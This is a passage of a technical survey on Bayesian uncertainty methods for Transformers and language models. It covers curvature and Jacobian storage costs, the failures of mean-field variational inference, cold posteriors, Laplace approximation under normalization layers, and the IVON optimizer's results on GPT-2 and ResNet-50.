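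Linearized prediction avoids the repeated draws but needs the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Cong and colleagues call the storage prohibitive for next-token prediction, because it grows with the number of parameters times the vocabulary size. For all the Llama weights, $J$ would take 860 TB at each token position. Rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices have only $2 \times 65{,}536 \times 32 \approx 4.2$ million parameters, but with 32,000 outputs their Jacobian still takes about 0.5 TB per position.

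Linearized prediction can still be practical in two cases. A multiple-choice question with five possible answers needs only five rows of the Jacobian, or 84 megabytes for the same adapters. For open-ended text, one can draw a weight displacement $\delta$ and compute only the product $J\delta$. Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this alongside an ordinary pass, with two or three times the computation of that pass, and avoids the impossible memory requirement of storing $J$. However, the method again needs several draws, and avoiding them was the main attraction of linearization.

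### Prohibitive costs and constant factors

The table sorts the costs for the Llama 2 7B shape, starting with those that no budget can cover.

| Item | Size | Relative to the ordinary model | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curvature matrix | 180 exabytes | 6.7 billion times the weights | once |
| Exact curvature block for each weight matrix | 0.9 exabytes | 34 million times the weights | once |
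| Jacobian for all weights | 860 TB | 32,000 times the weights | every token |
| Jacobian for rank-8 adapters | 0.5 TB | 20 times the weights | every token |
| EK-FAC | 96 GB | 3.7 times the layers' weights | once |
| K-FAC | 70 GB | 2.7 times the layers' weights | once |
| Diagonal curvature | 27 GB | 1 times the weights | once |
| Mean-field training with Adam | 216 GB | 2 times the training memory | throughout training |
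| Model average of ten draws | 21 GB of caches at 4,096 tokens | 10 times the computation | every token |

Each prohibitive item scales with the number of weights multiplied by either itself or the vocabulary size. Except for the adapters' Jacobian, these items would stay out of reach even if hardware improved a thousandfold. Everything from EK-FAC downwards needs between one and ten times the resources the model already uses. When recent papers call a posterior over all weights intractable, they are right about the exact posterior and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. They are wrong about a diagonal or Kronecker-factored posterior, which needs a one-time computation that is small next to pretraining. The exception is the vocabulary-sized factor, which grows with the vocabulary but can be replaced by a diagonal one.

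The tenfold computation for a model average is the most burdensome of the constant factors because it applies to every token a provider serves. Developers could easily accept storing 96 GB of curvature, but they would need strong evidence of better predictions before using ten times the computation to serve every user.

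## Why affordable weight posteriors have still done worse

Anyone with enough compute to train a model also has enough to fit a posterior with one variance per weight, or with two small matrices per layer. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, tried such posteriors on Transformers so small that computation hardly mattered. None improved on ordinary training, and the variational ones did far worse, so limited compute explains at most part of the problem.

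### Weight posteriors on small Transformers

Cinquin and colleagues used four data sets. Two were synthetic time series in which each value is a sum of cosines of earlier values plus noise. The others were English part-of-speech tagging, with about 205,000 training tokens, and the MNIST handwritten digits, with 48,000 training images. The Transformers had one attention head, one block (two for MNIST) and 32- or 64-dimensional token vectors. The MNIST model had about 25,000 weights if its feed-forward blocks had the usual inner width.

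For variational inference, the team tried five families of independent distributions: Gaussian, Laplace, logistic, Cauchy and Student. (The Laplace distribution is unrelated to the Laplace approximation.) They also fitted a linearized Laplace approximation, once to all the weights and once to the last layer only. They compared these methods with a single network trained by maximum likelihood, an ensemble of 30 such networks, and concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates.

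| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | Tagging accuracy | Tagging ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.979 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.983 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.971 | 0.026 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.981 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.964 | 0.031 |
| Gaussian VI, all weights | 0.101 | 3.18 | 0.097 | 0.871 | 0.052 |
| Gaussian VI, first attention layer | 0.959 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.034 |
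| Laplace, all weights | 0.972 | 0.088 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.048 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.972 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.958 | 0.048 |

An accuracy of 0.101 on ten digits is no better than guessing, and the NLL of 3.18 is worse, because giving every digit a probability of 0.1 yields 2.30. The other four variational families scored between 0.099 and 0.102 on MNIST and between 0.824 and 0.878 on tagging, so the shape of the distribution made little difference. On the harder time series, the mean squared error was 1.17 for ordinary training, 1.99 for Laplace and 2.95 for Gaussian VI. The same paper reports competitive results from making the attention weights random instead of the network's weights, which changes the architecture.

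The Laplace results are a much milder failure. A linearized Laplace posterior centres its outputs on those of the trained network, so it should hardly lose accuracy. The accuracy drop of about 0.01 may come from averaging only ten draws or from a different starting network.

The study shows that standard recipes can fail on a Transformer of 25,000 weights, but not what happens in a model several hundred thousand times larger. Its ordinary networks were already well calibrated, which left little room for a Bayesian method to help. Even the ensemble, usually hard to beat, raised the MNIST NLL from 0.074 to 0.113. A result at the level of guessing also suggests that something went wrong in training. In 2015 Blundell and colleagues reached an error of about 1.2% on the same digits with independent distributions over the weights of a fully connected network. Since mean-field inference can work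 on MNIST, the explanation must involve how it interacts with the Transformer, the prior or the optimizer.

### Correlated weights

The oldest suspect is the assumption that the weights are independent. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

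The best independent Gaussian gives weight $j$ the variance $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$, which is the variance that weight would have if the other were known. Here it is 0.19 instead of 1, so the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.44. This shrinkage is why textbooks describe mean-field inference as overconfident.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean-field variance of a prediction can be too large as well as too small. Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and under the true posterior each weight has variance 1 and the two have covariance 0.9. The mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so the variance of its prediction is $0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38$ for both of the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. For $(1, 1)$ this is a tenth of the true variance, $1 + 1 + 2 \times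 0.9 = 3.8$. For $(1, -1)$ it is almost twice the true variance, $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$.

The posterior has this shape if most training inputs lay near the line $x_1 = -x_2$, because such data constrain the difference between the weights but leave their sum uncertain. The mean-field posterior is then too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a user wants. Odgers and colleagues prove that in any Bayesian linear regression whose prior has the same variance in every direction, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the true one. In an extreme high-dimensional case, the mean-field posterior is as uncertain about familiar inputs as the prior.

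In linear regression, however, ignoring correlations between weights leaves the posterior mean intact, so it would harm the error bars but not the accuracy. For accuracy to suffer too, the network must have more than one layer.

### When the prior outweighs the data

In the variational objective, the expected loss grows with the number of examples and the divergence grows with the number of weights, so the divergence can outweigh the expected loss when there are few examples and many weights. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined a network with 50 hidden units, fitted to 506 records of Boston house prices with 13 inputs each. In 39 of the 50 units, the posterior for the output weight was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors for all the incoming weights exactly matched the prior.

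The objective favors switching units off. Once a unit's single output weight is held at zero, its 13 incoming weights no longer affect the prediction, so they can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the divergence. To test whether bad optimization was to blame, Trippe and Turner generated data from a known network and started inference at the true weights. Many units still switched off, though fewer did when there were more data. More flexible families also predicted worse. Fixed noise on every weight gave the most consistent results, learned variances came next, and a full covariance within each layer was usually worst, although the full-covariance version could not use a noise-reducing trick that the other two used.

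Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved this observation in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. For a fully connected network of any depth, with a fixed data set, Gaussian noise on the outputs and an odd activation function such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the layers get wider. The exact posterior's predictions do not converge to the prior's in this way.

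1. The prediction can move away from the prior's only as far as the divergence allows, and this distance shrinks with width. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and an input $x$ with $d$ entries,
$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_q f(x) - \mathbb{E}_p f(x)\big\| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/d}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p].$$
2. The divergence at the optimum has a ceiling that does not depend on width. The optimal $q$ must score at least as well as the prior itself, so its divergence cannot exceed the improvement in fit, and a fixed data set can supply only so much improvement.
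3. The predictions therefore approach the prior's as $M$ grows. The possible improvement in fit then goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

If the ceiling is 50 and $\|x\|^2 = d$, the mean prediction can move by at most 0.47 at a width of 10,000 and 0.047 at a width of a million.

The theorem does not directly apply to real networks, because with $N$ examples and $L$ hidden layers it requires a width $M$ much larger than $N^{L+1}$. For 48,000 examples and a single hidden layer, that is more than two billion units. It also fails for activations that are not odd, and Coker and colleagues construct a counterexample for ReLU. Their experiments are more worrying. On two training points, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed 1,000, and on every data set they tried the fit got worse with width, for ReLU as well as tanh. *The Sensitivity of Variational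 Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) likewise reports better results from networks with fewer hidden units.

Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024), in *BALI*, describe a related cause. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer with $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent posterior peaks. A single Gaussian cannot cover them all, and the objective favours solutions in which the peaks overlap, such as a return to the zero-centred prior. Their remedy treats each layer as a separate linear regression, whose posterior has only one peak. They tested it on fully connected networks, not Transformers.

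The divergence term alone probably doesn't explain the MNIST result of 2021. With a standard normal prior, a weight with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the divergence, so 25,000 such weights add 45,000. Fitting the data as well as the ordinary network does lowers the loss by about 2.2 per image compared with guessing, or 107,000 over 48,000 images. By this rough count, a good fit should have scored better than the prior, and the optimizer failed to find it.

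The balance between the data and the prior also depends on whether the model is being pretrained or fine-tuned. Pretraining a 6.74-billion-weight model on two trillion tokens supplies about 300 tokens per weight. Fine-tuning a few million adapter weights on a few thousand examples leaves about a thousand weights per example, so the prior can easily dominate.

Researchers usually repair the imbalance by giving the divergence less weight. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) shows that in two-layer networks the two terms balance only if the divergence is rescaled by the ratio of observations to neurons. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) instead multiplies the data term by the ratio of weights to examples.

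Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, show a limit of this repair in a linear network with one hidden layer. They multiply the divergence by $T = \tau/M^c$ and find that, as the width $M$ grows, no single schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior's predictions. With $c = 1/2$ and a suitable $\tau$, the mean matches, but the variance is still the prior's. With $c = 1$, the variance can match, but the mean is then the plain least-squares fit, as if there were no prior. For a width of 10,000, the two choices put $T$ on the order of 0.01 and 0.0001.

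### Priors on weights

A standard normal prior on each weight implies definite beliefs about the network's predictions. Cinquin and colleagues drew weights from such priors and examined the untrained networks' predictions on MNIST images. A sensible prior would produce predictions undecided between the ten digits, with an entropy of 2.3. The entropies ranged from about 1 to 2.3, so many untrained networks already strongly favored some digits.

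To find better priors, the team trained 900 ordinary Transformers and examined their weights. The weights of the models trained on MNIST and tagging looked Gaussian, while those of the time series models followed the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. Priors based on these findings improved the likelihood in almost every case, by up to 4% on the time series, 2% on tagging and 33% on MNIST.

On MNIST, the 27% improvement lowers the Gaussian posterior's NLL from 3.18 to 2.32, and the Laplace, logistic and Student posteriors also end at about 2.32. A model that gives every digit the same probability scores 2.30, so the better priors only replaced confident guesses with roughly uniform ones. This is what we would expect if the variational posterior had reverted to the prior, because changing the prior would then directly change the predictions.

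### Noisy gradients in high dimensions

Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute this poor performance to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. Most draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian fall near the mean, but when the dimension $D$ is large, almost all draws lie in a thin shell, or "soap bubble", about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, $\sqrt{D}$ is 4,096, so even with $\sigma = 0.01$ a typical draw lies 41 units from the mean. Two draws are typically even farther from each other, and their gradients can disagree so much that training stops fitting the data once the posterior becomes wide.

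Their alternative keeps the direction of the noise and replaces its length:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \circ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|}\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

One test used photographs of retinas, which a network of about 15 million weights had to sort into healthy eyes and eyes needing attention. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%. Plain mean-field inference reached 63.6%. It reached 93.9% with a set of ad hoc changes to the loss and the optimization, while a radial version reached 94.3% without them. An ensemble of three ordinary networks reached 93.9%. When the models could refer the 30% of images they were least sure about to an expert, plain mean-field inference got no better (62.6%), so its uncertainty estimates were useless for choosing which images to refer.

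This is good evidence that training was the problem, since the same independent Gaussians worked once the training changed. The evidence for the soap-bubble explanation is weaker. For the same $\sigma$, the radial noise on each weight is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$, so part of the gain may come from a narrower posterior.

### Cold posteriors

Many successful Bayesian networks depend on a modification that Bayes' rule does not sanction. They raise the posterior to a power,

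$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1, which concentrates it around its peaks. A close relative, tempering, raises only the likelihood to that power and amounts to reducing the weight of the divergence in variational inference. If a weight's posterior precision is 400 from the data plus 1 from the prior, a temperature of 0.5 makes it 802 in the cold posterior and 801 in the tempered one. For a weight that the data do not constrain at all, the precisions are 2 and 1. The two methods therefore differ mainly in weights about which the data say little.

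Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, made cold posteriors a serious problem for the field. They sampled weights with careful Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of using variational approximations. The posterior at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Lowering $T$ well below 1 improved the predictions considerably, for instance for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The researchers questioned the value of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

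By contrast, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that cooling was unnecessary for near-optimal results in their experiments and sometimes harmful. They attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors overstate how noisy the labels are. People labelled benchmarks such as MNIST carefully, so labelling the images again would teach us little. A lower temperature expresses the belief that the labels have little noise, although for classifiers it does not correspond exactly to any change of prior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, consider the effect neither surprising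 nor discouraging, because every model is wrong to some degree and a temperature can account for that.

Odgers and colleagues add a cause that applies even when the model is exactly right. In linear regression, cooling a mean-field posterior multiplies its variances by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. In the example of two correlated weights, $T = 0.53$ reduces the predictive variance on familiar inputs from 0.38 to the correct 0.2. On the unfamiliar input $(1, 1)$, the variance was already ten times too small, and cooling makes it 19 times too small. The correct temperature for that input would be 10. A temperature tuned on held-out data of the usual kind will therefore give good test results but make the posterior less useful for flagging unusual inputs, which is a large part of the reason for wanting one.

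*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the cold posterior effect as a puzzle. The effect matters for Transformers because a method that works only with a cooled posterior is harder to defend as Bayesian inference and has a temperature to tune as well.

### Normalization layers and the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation avoids noisy training but assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss plus the prior term. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network with normalization layers has no such minimum. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by any $k > 0$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because the layer divides the factor out. But a smaller $k$ always reduces the prior term $\|w\|^2/2\gamma^2$,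 and therefore the total. The scale at which training actually stops depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay, none of which is related to uncertainty.

In the Llama design, a single matrix can't be freely rescaled on its own, because each block's output is added to a running vector. But multiplying the embedding matrix and every matrix whose output is added to that vector by the same $k$ scales the whole vector, and the normalization before each block and before the output matrix removes the factor. Doubling a query matrix and halving the matching key matrix also leaves the function unchanged.

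The scale does affect the Laplace error bars. Suppose that at $k = 1$ an output changes by 1 per unit change in a weight, the data give the weight a curvature of 4, and the prior precision is 1. The variance of the output is then $1^2/(4+1) = 0.2$. At $k = 10$ the network computes the same function, but the output is ten times less sensitive to the weight, so the derivative is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.04. The variance becomes $0.01/(0.04+1) \approx 0.0096$, which makes the standard deviation 4.6 times smaller.

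The error disappears if the prior precision changes too. With a precision of $1/k^2 = 0.01$, the variance is $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$ again. This adjustment isn't possible with a single precision shared across layers, so Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate one for each normalized group of weights, in practice one per layer. To deal with the missing minimum, they keep the network linearized at its trained weights, find the weights that minimize the linearized network's loss, which always has a minimum, and use those weights to choose the prior precisions. Training the original network for longer doesn't replace this step, and in their tests it made the mismatch worse.

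On a small Transformer that classified digits given as sets of points, the naive method had an NLL of 0.310, and either recommendation reduced it to 0.162. On a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and K-FAC curvature, the corrections reduced the NLL from 0.570 to 0.194, and a simplified variant reached 0.109. The predicted means were the same in each comparison, so all the improvement came from better error bars. Normalization is therefore an obstacle to a careless Laplace fit, but there is a known remedy that needs no retraining.

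### Whether independent weights are expressive enough

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) disputes the common assumption that independence is the main weakness of mean-field inference. A weight posterior matters only through its predictions, and in a deep network a simple distribution over weights can produce a complicated distribution over predictions. For example, the products $m_1 = a b_1$ and $m_2 = a b_2$ can be correlated even though $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent. If $a$ is uncertain and $b_1 = b_2 = 2$, then $m_1$ and $m_2$ are always equal, so they are perfectly correlated.

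"Liberty or Depth" proves that the product of three or more matrices with independent entries can have correlations between every pair of its entries. A Kronecker-factored Gaussian, the kind of posterior that K-FAC gives, is a special case of such a product in which the outer matrices are fixed and the middle one has independent Gaussian entries. The paper also proves that mean-field weights in a network with two hidden layers can approximate any predictive distribution, provided the second hidden layer is wide enough.

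*Liberty or Depth* is compatible with the theorem of Coker and colleagues. It shows that a good mean-field posterior exists, whereas the theorem concerns the posterior that optimizes the variational objective, and the two can be very different. Farquhar, Smith and Gal acknowledge that their construction might score very badly on that objective.

In experiments on networks of about 1,000 weights, they sampled the true posterior and compared the best Gaussian with independent weights to the best Gaussian with a full covariance. The gap between the two was large in shallow networks but almost vanished in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with the mean-field method VOGN had an accuracy of 67.4% and an ECE of 0.029, against 66.4% and 0.080 for a Kronecker-factored method. But with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, the version with independent weights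 had about twice the ECE of the version with correlations (0.046 against 0.020 on one architecture, 0.057 against 0.028 on another), although its accuracy was the same or slightly higher.

VOGN's success also came with a reduced weight on the divergence, so it supports the view that independent weights can work in large networks but leaves open whether training with the unmodified objective can find them. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, attributes the problem to the optimizer, arguing that modern architectures suit independent Gaussians very well but the usual gradient-based training may not. That would explain why mean-field inference reached 63.6% on the retina images with one training recipe and 93.9% with another. It also makes the MNIST failure of 2021 weak evidence against variational Transformers in general, especially since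 IVON, which keeps the independent Gaussians and changes the optimizer, has given contrary results on much larger networks.

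## The case for variational training on an ordinary optimizer's budget

Researchers around Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Thomas Möllenhoff at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo developed the optimizer IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). They argue that independent Gaussians did badly on large networks because the usual optimizers handled the means and variances badly. IVON changes only the update rule, not the layers or the rest of the training pipeline. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the rule.

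### Natural gradients

Bayes by Backprop (Blundell and colleagues, 2015) updates means and standard deviations along the plain gradient, which ignores how much a change in those numbers alters the distribution. If a weight's standard deviation is 1, moving its mean by 0.01 barely changes the distribution (the KL divergence between the old and new Gaussians is 0.00005). If the standard deviation is 0.001, the same move covers ten standard deviations and the divergence is 50, so one learning rate can't suit both weights. For a weight with posterior precision 401, as in the Laplace example, plain gradient descent on the mean becomes unstable above a learning rate of about 0.005. At that rate, gradient descent takes about 200 steps to remove two thirds of the error in a weight with precision 1.

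Natural-gradient descent measures the length of a step by the change in the distribution. In general this requires inverting the Fisher matrix of $q$, but for Gaussians and other exponential families there is a shortcut. The natural gradient equals the plain gradient with respect to a different set of parameters, the averages of $w$ and $w^2$ under $q$, so no inversion is necessary. Let $\ell$ be the average loss, $s = 1/\sigma^2$ the precision of one weight, $s_0$ the prior precision and $\alpha$ a step size. The update for independent Gaussians is then

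$$s \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\big(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2 \ell] + s_0\big), \qquad m \leftarrow m - \frac{\alpha}{s}\big(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla \ell] + s_0 m\big).$$

The precision is a running average of the curvature plus the prior, and it settles at the value the variational condition requires, which is 401 in the example. The mean takes a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, so weights with high curvature and weights with almost none approach their targets at the same relative speed.

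Khan and Håvard Rue showed in 2023 that this rule also yields familiar algorithms as special cases. For instance, it becomes stochastic gradient descent if every variance is fixed at 1 and the loss is evaluated only at the mean. On this view, an ordinary optimizer is already a crude variational method, and learning the variances as well should not need a much larger budget.

### One step of IVON

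For each weight, IVON stores a mean $m$, a curvature estimate $h$ and a running average $g$ of the gradient. A weight decay $\delta$ acts as the prior, and an effective data size $\lambda$ is used in place of $N$. A step goes as follows.

1. Set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$ and draw $w = m + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard normal.
2. Run the minibatch through the network with the weights $w$ and backpropagate once. This gives the average gradient $\hat g$.
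3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(w-m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the curvature: $h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac12 (1-\beta_2)^2 (h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$.
5. Update the gradient average, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$, and divide it by $1-\beta_1^t$ at step $t$ to correct for its start at zero. Call the result $\bar g$.
6. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \eta\,(\bar g + \delta m)/(h+\delta)$. A clipping rule limits how far any weight can move.

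Step 3 estimates a second derivative from a single gradient. Suppose the loss near $m$ has slope $b$ and curvature $c$, and let $\Delta = w - m$. The gradient at $w$ is $b + c\Delta$, so $\hat h = b\Delta/\sigma^2 + c\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. Over many draws, $\Delta$ averages zero and $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ averages one, so $\hat h$ averages $c$. If the loss is not quadratic, $\hat h$ averages to the mean curvature under $q$. Bayes by Backprop computes nearly the same product, $\hat g\epsilon$, but uses it directly as a noisy gradient for $\sigma$, whereas IVON first averages it over thousands of steps.

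The last term in step 4 is there because $\hat h$ can be negative, and a negative $h+\delta$ would mean a negative variance. Write $P$ for the old value of $h + \delta$. The new value works out as

$$\frac{P^2 + \big(P + (1-\beta_2)(\hat h - h)\big)^2}{2P} \;\ge\; \frac{P}{2},$$

so a single bad estimate can at most double the variance, however wild it is.

IVON's predecessor VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton) avoided negative curvature estimates by using squared gradients, but it had to square each example's gradient separately. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the average of their squares is 1, while the square of their average is 0. Training software normally returns only the average gradient, and computing the individual squares roughly doubled the compute needed for training. Transformers make this harder, because the gradient for one text is a sum over all its tokens,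 and the square of that sum includes the cross terms between tokens. Storing a separate gradient for each of 100 texts would take 2.7 TB for a model the size of Llama 2 7B. VOGN also computes its squared gradients from the training labels, as the empirical Fisher matrix does, and Kunstner and colleagues documented how poorly that matrix measures curvature. IVON needs only the averaged gradient that any training run already produces.

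### Noise in the curvature estimate

A weight with $h = 0.09$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10{,}000$ has variance $1/(10{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.001$ and a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the draw is 0.03 above the mean and the gradient there is 0.02, the curvature estimate is $0.02 \times 0.03 / 0.001 = 0.6$, nearly seven times the current $h$.

Almost all of this estimate is noise. If the true curvature is 0.09, the perturbation changed the gradient by only 0.0027, and the remaining 0.0173 is the slope at the mean. A draw 0.03 below the mean would have given a gradient of 0.0146 and a curvature estimate of −0.44. The two estimates average 0.08, close to the true 0.09, but a single estimate is typically off by about 0.56. Differences between minibatches add further noise.

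The remedy is a very slow running average. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$, the estimate of 0.6 from a single draw would raise $h$ to 0.154 and cut the variance by 39%, while the estimate of −0.44 would raise the variance by 64%. Over a long run $h$ would fluctuate by about 0.13, more than its own size, compared with about 0.013 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 0.004 for $\beta_2 = 0.9999$. Errors in $h$ also affect accuracy, since step 6 divides by $h + \delta$.

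Because $h$ updates slowly, its starting constant influences it for many steps. At $\beta_2 = 0.9999$, that constant still has 90% of its weight after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A long pretraining run has enough steps for this influence to fade, but a short fine-tuning run ends before $h$ has moved far from the constant.

### Language models trained from scratch

The 2024 paper that introduced IVON reports using it to pretrain GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, on about 50 billion tokens of web text. Training took nearly the same time as with AdamW. The paper measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

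| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Reduction in NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

For AdamW, going from 355 to 773 million weights reduced the NLL by 0.109. At that rate, AdamW would need a model about a quarter larger to match IVON at 773 million weights, and IVON adds almost no computation. The theorem that the predictions of wide mean-field networks do not depend on their training data is barely relevant to these runs, since even the largest GPT-2 had about 65 training tokens per weight.

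The smallest gap between the optimizers, 0.2 in perplexity in 2024, is not secure. Daheim and colleagues trained the 125-million-weight model again and got perplexities of 18.4 for AdamW and 18.0 for IVON. IVON was ahead both times, but AdamW's result differed by 0.3 between the two studies, more than the 2024 gap. The largest model in these from-scratch runs has about a ninth as many weights as Llama 2 7B, so the runs provide little direct evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights.

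A developer deciding whether IVON provides variances without extra compute has to compare it with the best ordinary optimizer available, which may not be AdamW. *SOAP* describes an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system. On language models of 360 and 660 million weights trained with large batches, it needed over 40% fewer iterations and over 35% less time than AdamW.

### Posterior correction

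Daheim and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in IVON's training by adapting SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), a 2013 method. SVRG occasionally computes an accurate gradient at a reference point, using a very large batch, and uses it to correct the minibatches that follow. Suppose a minibatch gives a gradient of 0.9 at the current weights and 0.7 at the reference point, where the accurate gradient is 0.5. The minibatch overestimates the gradient by 0.2 at the reference point, so SVRG subtracts 0.2 from the current gradient to get 0.7, on the assumption that the error is the same at both points.

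Posterior correction applies this idea to the parameters of the posterior instead of a single set of weights, so it corrects the curvature estimates as well as the gradients. On logistic regression, plain IVON levelled off short of the best attainable accuracy, but the corrected version reached it.

On GPT-2 with 125 million weights, switching the correction on halfway through a 100,000-step run lowered perplexity at once. The final perplexity was 17.4, against 18.0 for plain IVON. But each corrected step takes about three times the computation, because it needs a gradient at the current weights, another at the reference point, and a share of the large-batch computation. Tripling the batch size of plain IVON took as much computation and gave similar results. In continued pretraining on a billion tokens of educational web text, the correction did help IVON cope with high learning rates, where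 it otherwise struggled, and also saved time compared with plain IVON.

The comparison with a tripled batch matters for the training budget because IVON's gradients carry extra noise from the randomly sampled weights. So far, a larger batch has removed this noise with as little compute as the more elaborate method.

### Calibration and regularization

A lower perplexity can have two causes. The model may rank the possible next tokens better, or it may rank them equally well and attach better probabilities to them. Weight noise can bring about both. For small variances, the loss that IVON minimizes is approximately

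$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(w)] \approx \ell(m) + \frac12 \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_j^2}(m).$$

The second term penalizes sharp curvature, so training moves the mean toward flat regions, which often generalize better. This regularization helps even when a user runs only one forward pass at the mean. Averaging predictions over several weight samples gives a separate improvement, mostly in calibration.

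The sum also shows why $\lambda$ matters. If $h$ matches the true curvature, the noise in each weight adds at most $1/(2\lambda)$ to the average loss. With 773 million weights, the noise can raise the loss by up to 0.04 per token when $\lambda = 10^{10}$, which is about the size of IVON's advantage, and by up to 0.4 when $\lambda = 10^9$.

The clearest evidence of a calibration gain comes from images. In 2024 a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, reached 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet with IVON and 75.2% with AdamW, with an ECE of 0.022 for IVON and 0.066 for AdamW. However, when Daheim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 again, IVON, AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent all reached similar accuracy. This weakens the evidence that IVON's noise also regularized the network, which the 2024 accuracy gain had suggested because better-scaled confidence alone can't raise accuracy. If the accuracies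 are level, IVON's remaining advantage on that task is better calibration.

For GPT-2, perplexity alone can't separate the two causes. That would require comparing AdamW with its confidence rescaled on held-out text, IVON evaluated at its mean, and IVON averaged over draws. Regularization is a plausible cause because the web text collection has roughly nine billion tokens, so a run of 50 billion went through it five or six times, and repeated text gives a model the chance to overfit. A developer with trillions of fresh tokens has less overfitting to prevent and might see a smaller gain.

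### Correlations that independent variances miss

IVON's posterior is still mean-field, so better optimization doesn't let it capture correlations between weights. Odgers and colleagues show exactly what this omission loses when the true posterior is Gaussian. The variances of the best independent approximation are weighted harmonic means of the eigenvalues of the true posterior's covariance, which are its variances along its principal axes. In the earlier example of two weights with correlation 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and their harmonic mean is 0.19, the variance that mean-field inference assigned to each weight.

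The smallest values dominate a harmonic mean. If a posterior has 100 axes, 99 with variance 1 and one with variance 0.0001, and every weight lies equally along all of them, the harmonic mean gives each weight a variance of about 0.01. One well-determined combination of weights therefore makes all 100 weights look well determined.

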